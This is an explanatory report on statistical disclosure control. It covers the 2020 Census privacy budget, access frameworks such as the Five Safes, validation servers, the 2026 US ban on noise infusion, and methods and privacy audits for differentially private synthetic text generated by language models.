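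In June 2021, the U.S. Census Bureau announced a privacy-loss budget of ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing (*Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results*). A test version in April had used 12.2. The Bureau's policy committee raised the budget after users of the test data asked for more accurate counts of towns, tribal areas, and racial and ethnic groups.

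Terada and colleagues traced how the Census Bureau arrived at the ε of 19.61 in its press release. The Bureau added the ε values of the two parts of the data. Adding their ρ values, 2.56 and 0.07, and then converting the sum to ε gives 17.44 at the Bureau's δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The Bureau's budget document contains this lower figure.

The redistricting data were only the first product. Bailie and colleagues compiled the budgets for all the main ones. The ε values below use the conversion formula given earlier, which is slightly looser than the one behind the 17.44:

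| Product | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Redistricting data | 2.63 | 18.2 |
| Demographic and housing characteristics | 12.66 | 46.8 |
| Detailed race and ethnicity file A | 19.78 | 62.5 |
| Detailed race and ethnicity file B | 17.79 | 58.3 |
| Supplemental household file | 2.52 | 17.7 |
| All together | 55.37 | 126.8 |

The total leaves out other products based on the same records, such as the population estimates, for which Bailie and colleagues could find no privacy budget. It also applies to an unusual unit, a single record after the Bureau has filled in missing responses. When a household doesn't respond, the Bureau may fill the gap by copying someone else's record. A person whose record was copied once has a ρ of at least 221, four times the stated total, and an ε of at least 364.

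### What so large an epsilon guarantees

Taken literally, ε = 19.61 allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of more than 300 million. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, calculated for the Bureau that an attack with a 1% false positive rate could reach a true positive rate of 99.9999997% without violating the published guarantee. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the algorithm's effects on redistricting, calls its overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

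Terada and colleagues reply that the conversion to ε makes the guarantee look much weaker than it is. They worked out the limits on an attack directly from ρ for the redistricting data, then found the ε that would impose the same limit under DP with δ = 0. They also estimated what the best possible attack would achieve against the actual noise:

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate that ρ allows | Equivalent ε | Estimated best attack |
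|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% |

The equivalent ε differs from row to row because each value matches the guarantee at only one false positive rate. The estimates approximate the Bureau's whole-number noise with a continuous normal distribution. Simulations by Kifer and colleagues, which used the actual noise and privacy budget, match the estimates to two decimal places.

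This is a good reason to stop quoting 19.61 as conclusive, but it is less reassuring about the census as a whole. An attack that detects nearly half of its targets at a 1% false positive rate is strong, though it requires the attacker to know everyone else's data. For the first two products in the budget table combined (ρ = 15.29), the same approximation gives a true positive rate of about 99.9% at the same false positive rate, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection against such an attacker.

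Other critics object to the loss of accuracy. Users of the test data told the Bureau that errors differed between large and small places, and between racially diverse and more uniform ones. Su, Su and Wang (2026), in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, calculated the exact privacy loss for the demographic and housing file instead of the upper limit the Bureau had used. They found that the Bureau could have cut the variance of the noise by 15% to 25% with the same privacy guarantee.

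A further complaint is that expressing a political decision as a Greek letter makes it look technical. No theorem determines how much accuracy a town should lose to protect its residents. The Bureau was open about this, and slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describe the budget as "set as policy, not hard-wired". But few of the people affected could have judged from "ε = 19.61" what the committee had decided for them, especially as the number in the press release was not the best available summary of the guarantee.

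The defenders mainly reply that the Bureau had no better option. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, a June 2026 blog post, that the Bureau chose DP because it kept the data most useful among the methods that stopped a known attack. In that attack, an intruder reconstructs individual records from published tables. On this account, the Bureau picked its parameters to get the most useful data at an acceptable practical risk, not to give a strong mathematical guarantee. Desfontaines adds that disclosure control also caused errors in earlier censuses, but users could more easily ignore them.

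For part of this, Bailie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abowd and colleagues, which found that the Bureau would have had to swap about 50% of households to resist reconstruction as well as the 2020 method did for the demographic and housing file. The reported swapping rate in 2010 was between 2% and 4%. A Bureau working group later compared ten approaches for protecting the 2030 block populations and again chose formally private noise, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. However, the Department of Commerce has since banned noise from the Bureau's statistics.

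The reply is convincing about the choice of method, but it gives up much of what was supposed to distinguish DP. If the evidence for safety is that a particular reconstruction attack fails, the Bureau is relying on attack tests again, as an agency without DP would. At these values, DP still provides a public algorithm, known error and a running total of the privacy loss. Those are real advantages over secret swapping rates, but they don't guarantee that no future attack will work.

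### A survey with 250 variables

Differential privacy is harder to apply to many surveys than to the census. The census asks everyone a few questions, while these surveys ask far fewer people far more questions, so the office has many more relationships to measure and fewer people in each cell. *Evaluation of Noise Infusion for Large-Scale Demographic Sample Survey (SDRN)* (Task, 2025), which its US government sponsor published in 2026, tested this on the Survey of Doctorate Recipients. The survey covers the careers of people with research doctorates, many of whom have a CV online that an intruder could match to the file.

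The project first compared methods on about 50 variables, using ε = 10 for the DP methods. It then tested three finalists on all 250 variables of the public-use file: suppressing identifying values, synthesis with decision trees, and a DP method that resembles the noisy-table approach above. The attack guesses whether a record was in the original data from its nearest neighbours in the released file, so 50% is no better than chance:

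| Method | Attack accuracy, 50 variables | Attack accuracy, 250 variables | Unique records copied exactly, 250 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 83% | 73.2% | 19.1% |
| Decision trees | 75% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Differential privacy | 43–59% | 50.2% | 0% |

The range for 50 variables covers four DP methods, including early versions of the finalist. The trees produced the most useful data. They preserved almost all the correlations between variables, and a regression of income on type of employer gave nearly the same result as it did on the original data. The DP file lost some correlations, did worse for small groups and created too many people in some combinations of income and employer, so its regression lines diverged from the real ones. Suppression removed information from more than 80% of records but still left many of them exposed.

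Task reports that the project recommended decision trees for partial synthesis. The agency would replace facts that outsiders can look up, such as age and marital status, and publish confidential answers, such as salary and job satisfaction, unaltered. According to the evaluation, this protects people less than differential privacy would. Under the standard definition of differential privacy, partial synthesis provides no guarantee for the answers respondents would most want to keep private.

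The attack results support the recommendation less than they seem to. Task attributes the trees' improvement, from 75% to 49.5%, to the extra randomness of more trees. A weaker attack could also explain the improvement, since the consensus panel's attacks weakened when they compared more attributes. The tree results also appear to come from files in which the trees generated every variable. A partially synthetic file, which keeps most of its true values, would need a separate test, starting with an intruder who knows a colleague's salary and looks for the matching row.

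## Access controls, and what changes when data are released openly

The risk that a colleague will identify a respondent depends on who can open the file. If anyone can download it, someone who works with a respondent may well do so. If only 50 approved researchers can use it, in a supervised room, it is unlikely that one of them knows a respondent's salary and will look for the matching row. The agency can then leave more true values in the file.

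### The Five Safes

Felix Ritchie devised the most common framework for this reasoning at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the winter of 2002–03, to describe the office's secure laboratory. The Five Safes split a decision about access into five questions:

| Safeguard | Question for the agency |
|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? |
| Safe people | Will these users follow the rules? |
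| Safe settings | Does the place where they work prevent misuse? |
| Safe data | How much could someone learn from the file itself? |
| Safe outputs | Could the results they take away reveal anything about a respondent? |

The answers are matters of degree, and a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. Ritchie's first version left out safe data because researchers in the laboratory used very detailed records, which the other four safeguards protected. When anyone can download the file, the agency controls none of those four, so the file itself has to be safe.

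The level of risk an agency can accept in a file therefore depends on the other four safeguards. Suppose that anyone who tries to identify a respondent in a certain file has a 20% chance of success, and that one user in a thousand tries:

| | Research centre | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 20,000 |
| Expected attempts | 0.05 | 20 |
| Expected identifications | 0.01 | 4 |
| Chance of success that keeps expected identifications at 0.01 | 20% | 0.05% |

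To publish the file openly at the same overall risk, the agency would have to make each attempt 400 times less likely to succeed. Even that may not be enough, because without vetting and penalties, more than one user in a thousand might try. The agency has little evidence for estimating how many would, since people who try in secret don't report it. The Five Safes framework doesn't provide an estimate either, because it is a list of questions with no threshold for passing. Critics also object that it treats disclosure risk as fixed when it changes over time.

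### Research data centres

A research data centre relies mostly on safe people, settings and outputs. In the US, researchers at the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers take an oath to protect the data. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Methods Handbook*, anything they produce from internal data stays confidential until it has passed disclosure review. The Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) apply this rule even to notes, programs and written summaries. To release output, the researcher prepares a request, and the centre's administrator reviews it. A disclosure avoidance officer then approves it or takes it to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board.

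Reviewers have to look for unreported results that a reader could work out. *Automated Synthetic Data Validation* (Habib, Pires and colleagues) gives an example from the Bureau's rules. A researcher wants to report that a group has six people and that four are men. A reader could work out that at most two are women, which is below the minimum group size of three, so the researcher must also withhold the number of men.

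### Servers that check synthetic results

Research centres are expensive to run and slow to use. An agency can instead give people synthetic data and let them check their results against the real records without seeing those records.

A verification server lets users judge whether to trust a synthetic result without seeing the real one. The user submits an analysis, the server runs it on both the synthetic and the real file, and the user receives only a measure of how closely the two results agree. The measure might be the overlap between the two confidence intervals, as in Raab's Edinburgh test.

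A validation server reruns a researcher's analysis on the real data and returns the result after a disclosure check. The Census Bureau has offered manual validation for its synthetic SIPP and business files. According to Habib and colleagues, researchers wrote their programs on a server outside the Bureau that was set up much like the Bureau's internal servers, so that the code would run on both. Staff then ran the code on the confidential records and reviewed the output.

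These checks take a lot of staff time, so Habib and colleagues built a prototype that automates the routine ones. It compares the number of estimates with the number of respondents. It also looks for numbers that need rounding, groups that are too small, and areas with fewer people than the smallest congressional district. A person still makes the final decision.

The team also tested adding noise to the real results. It estimated how much a result would change if any one respondent's record were dropped or duplicated, and aimed to add more noise to the results that depend most on one person. This method is fast enough for many kinds of analysis, but it does not provide a differential privacy guarantee because it does not account for people unlike anyone already in the data.

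### How repeated questions leak

Twenty women from Northfield took part in the invented survey, and one of them is the vet. A user asks a validation server for the relapse rate among these women and gets 35%, or 7 of 20. The user then asks for the rate among those who are not vets and gets 36.8%, or 7 of 19. Both groups meet the minimum size of three, but the user can combine the answers to learn that the vet did not relapse. Rounding both rates to the nearest five percentage points would not prevent this, because both would become 35%, and the only counts that fit are 7 of 20 and 7 of 19.

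A verification server can leak the same fact if it reports exact differences. Suppose the synthetic relapse rate for the 20 women is 40% and the server reports a gap of 5 points. The real rate is either 35% or 45%. If a second synthetic file gives 30% and the gap is again 5 points, the real rate must be 35%. The user can repeat this for the group without the vet and subtract as before. Yes-or-no answers slow the attack but don't stop it. If the user can choose the limit in "is the gap below this many points?", four questions are enough to find the gap from the first file. *ReconSyn* used similarity scores in much the same way to recover whole records.

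A refusal can also reveal information. If the server declines to answer whenever fewer than three people in a group relapsed, the user learns from a refusal that the number is zero, one or two.

The agency can limit how many questions each user asks and compare every request with earlier ones. It has to compare requests across users too, because two people can each ask one of two questions that are revealing only in combination. If it adds noise under differential privacy, it can instead track the total privacy loss. If each answer uses ρ = 0.01 of a total allowance of ρ = 1 (an ε of about 8.4 at δ = 10⁻⁶), the agency can answer 100 questions. This limit covers all users for as long as the agency wants the guarantee to hold, so 100 is very few for a popular survey.

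### What open release changes

Open release removes these controls and also gives attackers time to obtain more data and better tools. An agency that tested a file for use in a research centre therefore has to change the assumptions behind the test before it publishes the file:

| What changes | Input to the risk evaluation | What to assume for an open file |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting of users | Prior knowledge | Some users know a respondent well |
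| No contract or penalty | Chance that a user tries | Higher, with no legal deterrent to rely on |
| No limit on attempts | Number of attempts | Unlimited, and invisible to the agency |
| No output checks | Material available to the attacker | Every row and column, in any combination |
| No way to withdraw the file | Time horizon | As long as the facts could harm someone |
| Later releases | Outside data | Files that do not exist yet |
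| Better tools | Strength of the attack | Stronger than any attack tested so far |

Open release matters because it brings in people who know different things and try different methods. Repeating the same attack on one published file only gives the same answer. Stadler and colleagues found that different attacks can expose different people, so an evaluation for open release should record the attacker's best result against each respondent across all the attacks and sets of key variables tested, rather than the average.

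Disclosure risk from an open release can outlast the release itself, because copies survive. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that Census Bureau leaders said in August 2026 that the Bureau still removes a record when it detects a re-identification in a product. Removal ends the exposure when the data are held in a research centre, but a record in a public file stays exposed to anyone who has already downloaded it.

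Later releases can undo protection that was adequate at first. Suppose an agency runs two surveys a year apart and publishes age in five-year bands. If an intruder can link a woman's rows in the two files, and she moves from the 55–59 band to the 60–64 band, the intruder learns that she was 59 in the first survey, which neither file reveals on its own. The agency can check a new file against its own earlier ones, but it can't foresee what a data broker or another agency will publish.

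An agency cannot test a release against tools that nobody has built yet. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders have acknowledged that AI tools create new ways to re-identify people and make risk harder to model. The agency can add a safety margin, but has little basis for choosing its size.

AI developers can also avoid some of these problems, for instance by letting approved researchers study user data inside the company's systems, or by testing models on a server without publishing the test questions.

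Differential privacy is most useful for open files because its guarantee also covers later attacks. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce prohibited its two statistical agencies from using differential privacy.

### The US ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), issued as Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026 and covers the statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Under the order, the agencies should prefer coarsening (rounding, grouping or publishing ranges). They may suppress values only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat the accuracy or usefulness of the product. They may not use noise infusion, which the order defines as modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries.

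The order does not mention synthetic data, and an earlier Census Bureau standard listed data swapping, synthetic data and noise infusion as separate techniques. The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board addressed the question on 31 July in guidance document DS025. Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a research and advocacy group, explains that the guidance classifies synthetic data by use. Staff may still use it to fill in missing answers, model small areas, run simulations and develop code for validation servers. They may not use it as the final protection for a published product, for example by replacing sensitive answers in the American Community Survey (ACS).

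The same synthetic file could therefore be lawful as a practice file but unlawful as a publication. The SIPP Synthetic Beta might qualify as a practice file if its users always obtain their final results from the real records. Raab's method is harder to classify because it protects respondents by coarsening tables before any synthesis begins, so synthesis is arguably not the final protection. But the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, counts "the use of synthetic data" as noise infusion without limiting this to cases where synthesis is the final protection.

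DS025 still permits some random methods, such as probabilistic rounding, in which a count of 7 might become 5 with 60% probability and 10 with 40% probability. The Bureau must approve this method for each product and is not allowed to use it for the 2030 Census. Jarosz and colleagues say the permitted random methods leave the underlying records intact. That is a weak basis for distinguishing them from prohibited methods, since the 2020 census algorithm also left the confidential records intact and added its noise to counts.

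#### The Bureau's reasons

Quinterno (2026) notes in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that the published order gave no reason for the change. Bureau officials have since justified the change by saying that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trusted, and that it is hard to explain to the people who use them. George Cook, the acting director, said that under the order the Bureau will "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Officials also argue that users can see the effects of coarsening and suppression and allow for them.

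The last argument has some force, because readers can see when a cell is blank but can't tell a noisy count from any other. It applies more to swapping at secret rates than to differential privacy, where the agency can publish the amount of noise. Jarosz and colleagues report that officials offered anecdotes about trust but no solid research.

#### The objections

Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, published the best-known criticism of the order with other leaders in the field. They argue in *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) that it sends the agencies back to techniques from the early 1970s. The Bureau had used swapping for the census since 1990, noise in its workforce statistics since 2002 and differential privacy for commuting data since 2008. With these methods, it could safely publish more detail than with coarsening and suppression. Dwork and the co-signers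 expect the order to produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both.

They illustrate the loss of protection with a county that has two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each has one brewery and one bottling company. The agency can't publish the number of employees at any single business, so it publishes totals for pairs. The example works with these invented figures:

| Published total | Businesses included | Employees |
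|---|---|---|
| Beer-related, North Bend | North brewery + North bottler | 17 |
| Beer-related, South Bend | South brewery + South bottler | 29 |
| Brewing, whole county | North brewery + South brewery | 32 |
| Bottling, whole county | North bottler + South bottler | 14 |

These four totals don't determine the number of employees at any single business. But two of the businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, are publicly owned. If the agency also publishes their combined total, 21, a reader can add it to the brewing total and subtract the South Bend total: 32 + 21 − 29 = 24. The South Bend businesses cancel out, leaving twice the North Bend brewery's staff. The brewery therefore has 12 employees, and the other three counts follow by subtraction.

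The example shows that grouping can fail even when every published group looks safe. Other forms of coarsening could still work here. Rounding each total to the nearest ten, for instance, would leave the brewery's size uncertain by several employees in either direction. But Quinterno points out that rounding protects small counts poorly and stops totals from adding up.

Small places are likely to lose the most detail. In North Carolina, 59% of incorporated municipalities have 2,500 residents or fewer. The last census redistricting file without added noise dates from 1980. Census Bureau officials cautioned that it had less detail on race, no count of the voting-age population, and block-level figures only for some areas.

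Critics also question the motive for the order. Dwork and the co-signers say that it serves political interests and bypassed legally required procedures. They cite an explainer in which the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director, complains that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. However, census law makes it a crime to publish data that identify a respondent. Jarosz and colleagues add that leaked plans for the 2030 Census use the order as a pretext for dropping questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. According to Quinterno, the Commerce Department holds that the ban is a policy choice it can make internally. The motive matters for public trust in the Bureau, but it doesn't affect whether coarsening protects respondents.

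### The transition, and changes since August

The order applies only to new products, so the published 2020 census data stay as they are. The Bureau may also keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. In August it said that it was not discontinuing any products, but many will change:

| Product | Timetable |
|---|---|
| ACS one-year estimates for 2025 | Normally September; the Bureau later scheduled them for 29 October 2026 |
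| ACS five-year estimates for 2021–2025 | Normally December; the Bureau now aims for January 2027 |
| All ACS products | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| 2030 Census | Demonstration data in mid-2027, decisions in 2028 after public feedback |
| Workforce statistics based on state records | Noise continues until about 12 states revise agreements that require it |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is still looking for an alternative to noise |
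| Quarterly Financial Report | Returns to suppression |

The ACS release dates have moved more than once. On 4 August 2026, the Census Bureau left the date for the one-year estimates open while it looked for "DAO-compliant solutions". A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, urged the Commerce Secretary to help the Bureau resolve the delay. In October, the Bureau announced a new date for the one-year estimates and kept the usual minimum population of 65,000 for the main estimates. On 4 December, it said it was working toward a January release for the five-year estimates.

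The five-year estimates will mix data protected under the old and new rules for some time. The 2021–2025 file has four years under the old rules and one under the new. Hart reports that the first fully compliant file is due in 2029, while Jarosz and colleagues say it will be the file for 2029. The second account fits, because 2025 to 2029 are the first five years under the new rules. On the normal schedule, that file would appear in December 2030.

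Outside researchers who publish results from a research data centre may still protect them with noise if the report states that the views are the author's own. The order thus limits how the Bureau can protect its own publications, but leaves more freedom in work that relies on safe people and settings. Jarosz and colleagues expect more researchers to need the centres as public files lose detail, and report worries about cost and delays at smaller institutions.

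The order also doesn't bind other departments. Brookings' *Sharing more, protecting more* describes how the tax authority's statistics division and the Urban Institute, a research organisation, have been developing synthetic tax data with validation servers. A separate project led by a National Science Foundation agency is producing synthetic versions of a survey of new doctorate holders. Whether a US federal agency may publish synthetic data now depends partly on its department.

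### What policy can decide

Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired its public session on the order in August, called the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart agrees and applies the point to differential privacy, arguing that Bureau staff long presented the choice of epsilon as technical. This criticism is not entirely fair, because the Bureau described the privacy budget as policy in its 2023 slides.

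At least three people in the audience at the August session accepted that officials may put accuracy first, but objected that banning a method is a technical decision. The objection is a good one, because accuracy favours coarsening only if a missing number does not count as an error. Suppose a town has 40 children under five and its county has 400. With noise, the Bureau might publish 43 for the town. With coarsening, it might publish an exact 400 for the county and nothing for the town. Someone planning a nursery in the town would be better served by the noisy figure.

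Officials can decide which of these users to serve, and so whether synthetic data may be published, but not how much a set of tables reveals. The Bureau says that its interpretation of the confidentiality law has not changed and that it still may not publish data from which someone could reconstruct individual responses. If it can't add noise or accept more risk, it has to publish less detail. How much less depends on calculations like the one for the breweries, across every table the Bureau publishes. Differential privacy gave it a running total for this purpose. As of August, according to Hart, the Bureau had not yet explained what would replace it.

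## Synthetic text that language models derive from private records

Suppose the health office also holds the messages that its 500 respondents sent to a support service. In one, the Northfield vet wrote, "I haven't slept since I put down the Hendersons' herd." The message doesn't give her age, sex, occupation or district, but her neighbours would know who wrote it. The office wants to publish synthetic messages so that researchers can study how people ask for help. A language model can write them, but the office can't check them with most of the measures it would use on a table.

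### Why text strains the tabular measures

The Hendersons' herd is a key variable in the vet's message that nobody would have listed in advance, and her next message might identify her through something else. Even a message with no facts in it can identify her if she uses an expression that a colleague recognises from her emails.

Membership attacks on tables compare summaries such as column averages. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* that text has no such obvious statistics, and that studies of synthetic text tend to leave out membership attacks.

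The unit of privacy is also harder to define. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, most papers on differentially private (DP) text don't discuss the unit, which suggests that they protect one training example at a time. The developer decides what counts as an example. Splitting each document into paragraphs increases the number of examples, which makes the same ε easier to achieve, but the guarantee then covers only a single paragraph. Two papers can therefore report the same ε for very different levels of protection.

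Emails are harder to protect because each has a sender and one or more recipients. A developer can attribute each email to all of them, then select a set in which nobody is a sender or recipient more than, say, twice. This still may not protect people who only appear in the text, such as the Hendersons if five patients mention their herd. Some researchers would prefer to protect each secret, however many people repeat it, but software would first have to recognise what is secret and where in the text it begins and ends.

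### From real messages to synthetic ones

**Prompting with real records** is the simplest method. The office gives a model each message and asks for a new version. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, instructing it not to copy sentences or include personal information. Such instructions provide no formal privacy guarantee. A model can change every word of the vet's message and still describe someone who lost sleep after killing a neighbour's cattle.

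**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on the messages, then prompting it to write new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning has no guarantee either, because the model can memorise what it reads. The DP version limits the influence of each training example:

1. The software picks a random batch of messages.
2. For each message, it calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that message more probable.
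3. It shrinks any change that exceeds a set size.
4. It adds the changes together, adds random noise and updates the weights.

Training repeats these steps many times. The guarantee covers the finished weights and any text generated from them. However, the accounting can be wrong because it usually assumes that the software draws each message independently, whereas most software shuffles the messages and processes them in fixed-size batches. Ponomareva and colleagues cite research in which the true ε was up to four times the calculated one.

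**Noisy aggregation at inference** does not change the model's weights. The office divides the messages among many prompts, each a request for a similar message. For each prompt, the model computes a set of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The software combines these sets with noise, picks one token, adds it to all the prompts and repeats the process. The privacy guarantee covers the text generated so far, and each new token uses more of the privacy budget. At ε = 10, about 1,000 private records yield roughly 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each. Some methods save budget by using the private records only when a model that hasn't seen them would predict something different. If one patient's messages appear in several prompts, the guarantee for that patient is weaker.

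**Private evolution** never shows the private messages to the model that writes the text. They only vote on candidates:

1. The office prompts a model to write a large pool of candidate messages, without using any private data.
2. A second model converts every candidate and every real message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Each real message votes for the candidate with the closest embedding.
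4. The office adds noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the highest totals.
5. The first model writes variations on those candidates, and the voting starts again.

The vet's message might vote for a candidate about farm animals, but the noise added to the vote counts would hide a single vote. The guarantee covers the noisy counts from all the rounds, and it extends to the synthetic text because the text depends on the private messages only through those counts. To protect each patient rather than each message, the office has to scale down the votes of patients who sent many messages. It also has to write the prompts without reading the messages, since the guarantee would not cover anything staff learned from them. Ponomareva and colleagues leave open how to write good prompts for data that nobody may look at.

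| Method | How it uses the private messages | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with real records | The model reads them | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | The model trains on them | Nothing |
| DP fine-tuning | The model trains on them with noise | The weights, and any amount of text from them |
| Noisy aggregation | Many prompts contain them, and noise hides each one's influence | The text generated so far |
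| Private evolution | They vote on candidates | The noisy votes, and any text chosen or written using them |

With tens of thousands of records, DP fine-tuning almost always gives the most useful text. With fewer than 1,000, according to Ponomareva and colleagues, only private evolution can work, so the health office has little choice. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) describes a newer method that adds the noise to the embeddings of the private texts, then steers a model to write text that matches the noisy embeddings. It produced more useful text than either private evolution or DP fine-tuning in tests on two datasets.

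### What the base model had already read

All these guarantees compare the release made with the vet's data to the one the office would have made without it. Both start from the same base model, which had already learned from other text. Suppose the vet had also written about the Hendersons' herd on a public forum, and the base model memorised the post. If 3% of the files that the office might generate mention the herd whether or not her messages are in the data, the release meets the definition even at ε = 0. Her neighbours may still read about the herd in a file of messages from people treated for alcohol dependence.

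The guarantee therefore typically covers only the private dataset and not the pretraining data, as Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge. DP methods for tables mostly avoid this gap, because a synthesiser that fits noisy counts is not pretrained. Generating useful DP text without a pretrained model remains unsolved. The gap is probably widest for private evolution, in which the base model writes every candidate. That method also works poorly on subjects missing from the pretraining data, so it depends on data that the guarantee does not cover.

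Amin and colleagues argue that a hospital in this position needs to know how much its own records add to the disclosure risk the base model already poses. This is a sensible measure for the hospital, which controls only its own records, but it is less useful to a patient, who is exposed whether the information comes from those records or from the base model.

### Planting records to test the text

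An auditor can measure leaks by adding artificial records to the training data and looking for traces of them in the output. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure leaks this way when the attacker sees only the synthetic text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and separately on 120,000 news articles. For each dataset, they prepared 1,000 artificial records and added about half of them to the training data, 12 times each. Each fine-tuned model then generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones in its dataset.

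Their best attack counts how often each word follows another in the synthetic text, and uses the counts to calculate how probable the wording of a planted record is. Common wording is probable in any text, so the attacker divides the result by the average for text from four other models, two of which trained on the record. Two weaker attacks look for the 25 synthetic texts that are most similar to the planted record, in words or in meaning. The researchers also attacked the fine-tuned model directly, using the probabilities it gave each record. The figures are AUCs, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing:

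| Planted records | Attack on the model | Word pairs | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real film-review excerpts | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Unusual generated text, film reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| Real news text | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| Unusual generated text, news | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

The model memorised unusual text best, but less of that text appeared in its synthetic output. When asked for a film review, the model starts with words that often open film reviews, so a planted string of near-random words never appears. As the planted text became stranger, the attack on the model improved, while the score for the attack on the synthetic text fell towards 0.5. An auditor who uses the strangest possible records, as is standard when testing models, would therefore wrongly conclude that the synthetic text is safe.

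Planted records work best when they open with ordinary text, which makes the model likely to begin its own text in a similar way, and end with surprising text, which leaves a trace that is easier to recognise. For the film reviews, records with 30 ordinary words followed by 20 generated ones gave an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.673 for fully generated records. For the news articles, 20 ordinary words worked best, with an AUC of 0.716 compared with 0.692.

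Training records leave only faint traces in the synthetic text. On average, 29.6 of a planted record's word pairs appeared somewhere in the text when the model had trained on the record, compared with 28.0 when it had not. Long copied passages were rare. A record had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the text as from the model. Publishing the text while keeping the model private therefore gives real protection, though a patient who repeats the same story in a dozen messages loses much of it.

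Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the Enron emails, a public collection from a bankrupt energy company, to which they had added 3,000 planted records, each repeated ten times. They used the model to generate 100,000 synthetic emails and trained a second model on them. If the second model assigns a planted record a higher probability than the original base model does, the record was probably in the private data. This attack was far more sensitive than counting word pairs, because the second model can pick up small changes in topic and wording across all the synthetic emails.

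Given the first 50 tokens of a record, the second model also produced the next ten, or something close to them, more often for planted records than for similar ones the researchers had held back. But the same attack worked much better on the fine-tuned model than on the synthetic emails.

Mitchell and colleagues generated their planted records without reading any private emails, so the records contain no private information and staff can inspect them freely. But planted records measure the exposure of artificial text that is usually repeated many times, whereas most of the office's patients will have described a given event only once.

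### Real records that appear once

Sun and colleagues targeted unusual real records that appeared once each in hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU laws. For each setting, they generated 100 synthetic files, about half of them with a target in the training data, and tried 32 ways of scoring how much a file resembled the target. After ordinary fine-tuning, the best scoring method reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of the four datasets, and identified 34% to 61% of the targets at a false positive rate below 5%.

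The discharge summaries seemed safer, with an AUC of 0.64, but the AUC rose to 0.77 when the researchers instead chose patients with at least eight of the recorded conditions. An auditor who looks for unusual records in only one way can miss the people most at risk, and this also happens with tabular data.

With DP fine-tuning, the best AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.65. Sun and colleagues conclude that some leakage remains at every privacy budget they tried. The AUCs alone are weak evidence for this, because each is the best of 32 scores, picked after seeing the results. The best of 32 useless scores could easily reach 0.6 by luck with only about 50 files of each kind. A more persuasive sign of leakage is that unusual records remained easier to detect than randomly chosen ones under DP, since luck should help equally with both.

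The study also found that a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage, and that these were different records from one release to the next. Random error in the scores could produce a similar pattern. If the pattern is real, the office can't identify in advance which patients will be exposed and has to test each release.

### Leaks that would have happened anyway

Amin and colleagues, all but one of them based solely at Google, developed a test that needs no planted records, no extra models and no access to the generator. They define a disclosure as information that is rare in the private data and reappears in the synthetic text. They looked for three classes:

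| Class | What counts as rare | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | A name, phone number, account number or similar detail that only one person's data contain | The same detail in the synthetic text |
| Regurgitation | A sequence of 11 to 20 words that only one person's data contain | The same sequence in the synthetic text |
| Semantic reconstruction | The 5% of records whose meaning is least like that of their ten nearest neighbours | A synthetic record with a very similar meaning |

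A model that has learned what phone numbers look like will sometimes produce a real one by chance, so a match does not prove a leak. To allow for this, the auditor flips a coin to assign each person in the data to a training set, which the generator gets, or a holdout set, which the auditor keeps. The generator never reads the holdout records, so it can't have copied a match from them. Amin and colleagues call these matches phantom disclosures. All of a person's records have to go into the same set. If half of the vet's messages went into each, a leak from the training half could look like a phantom disclosure in the other.

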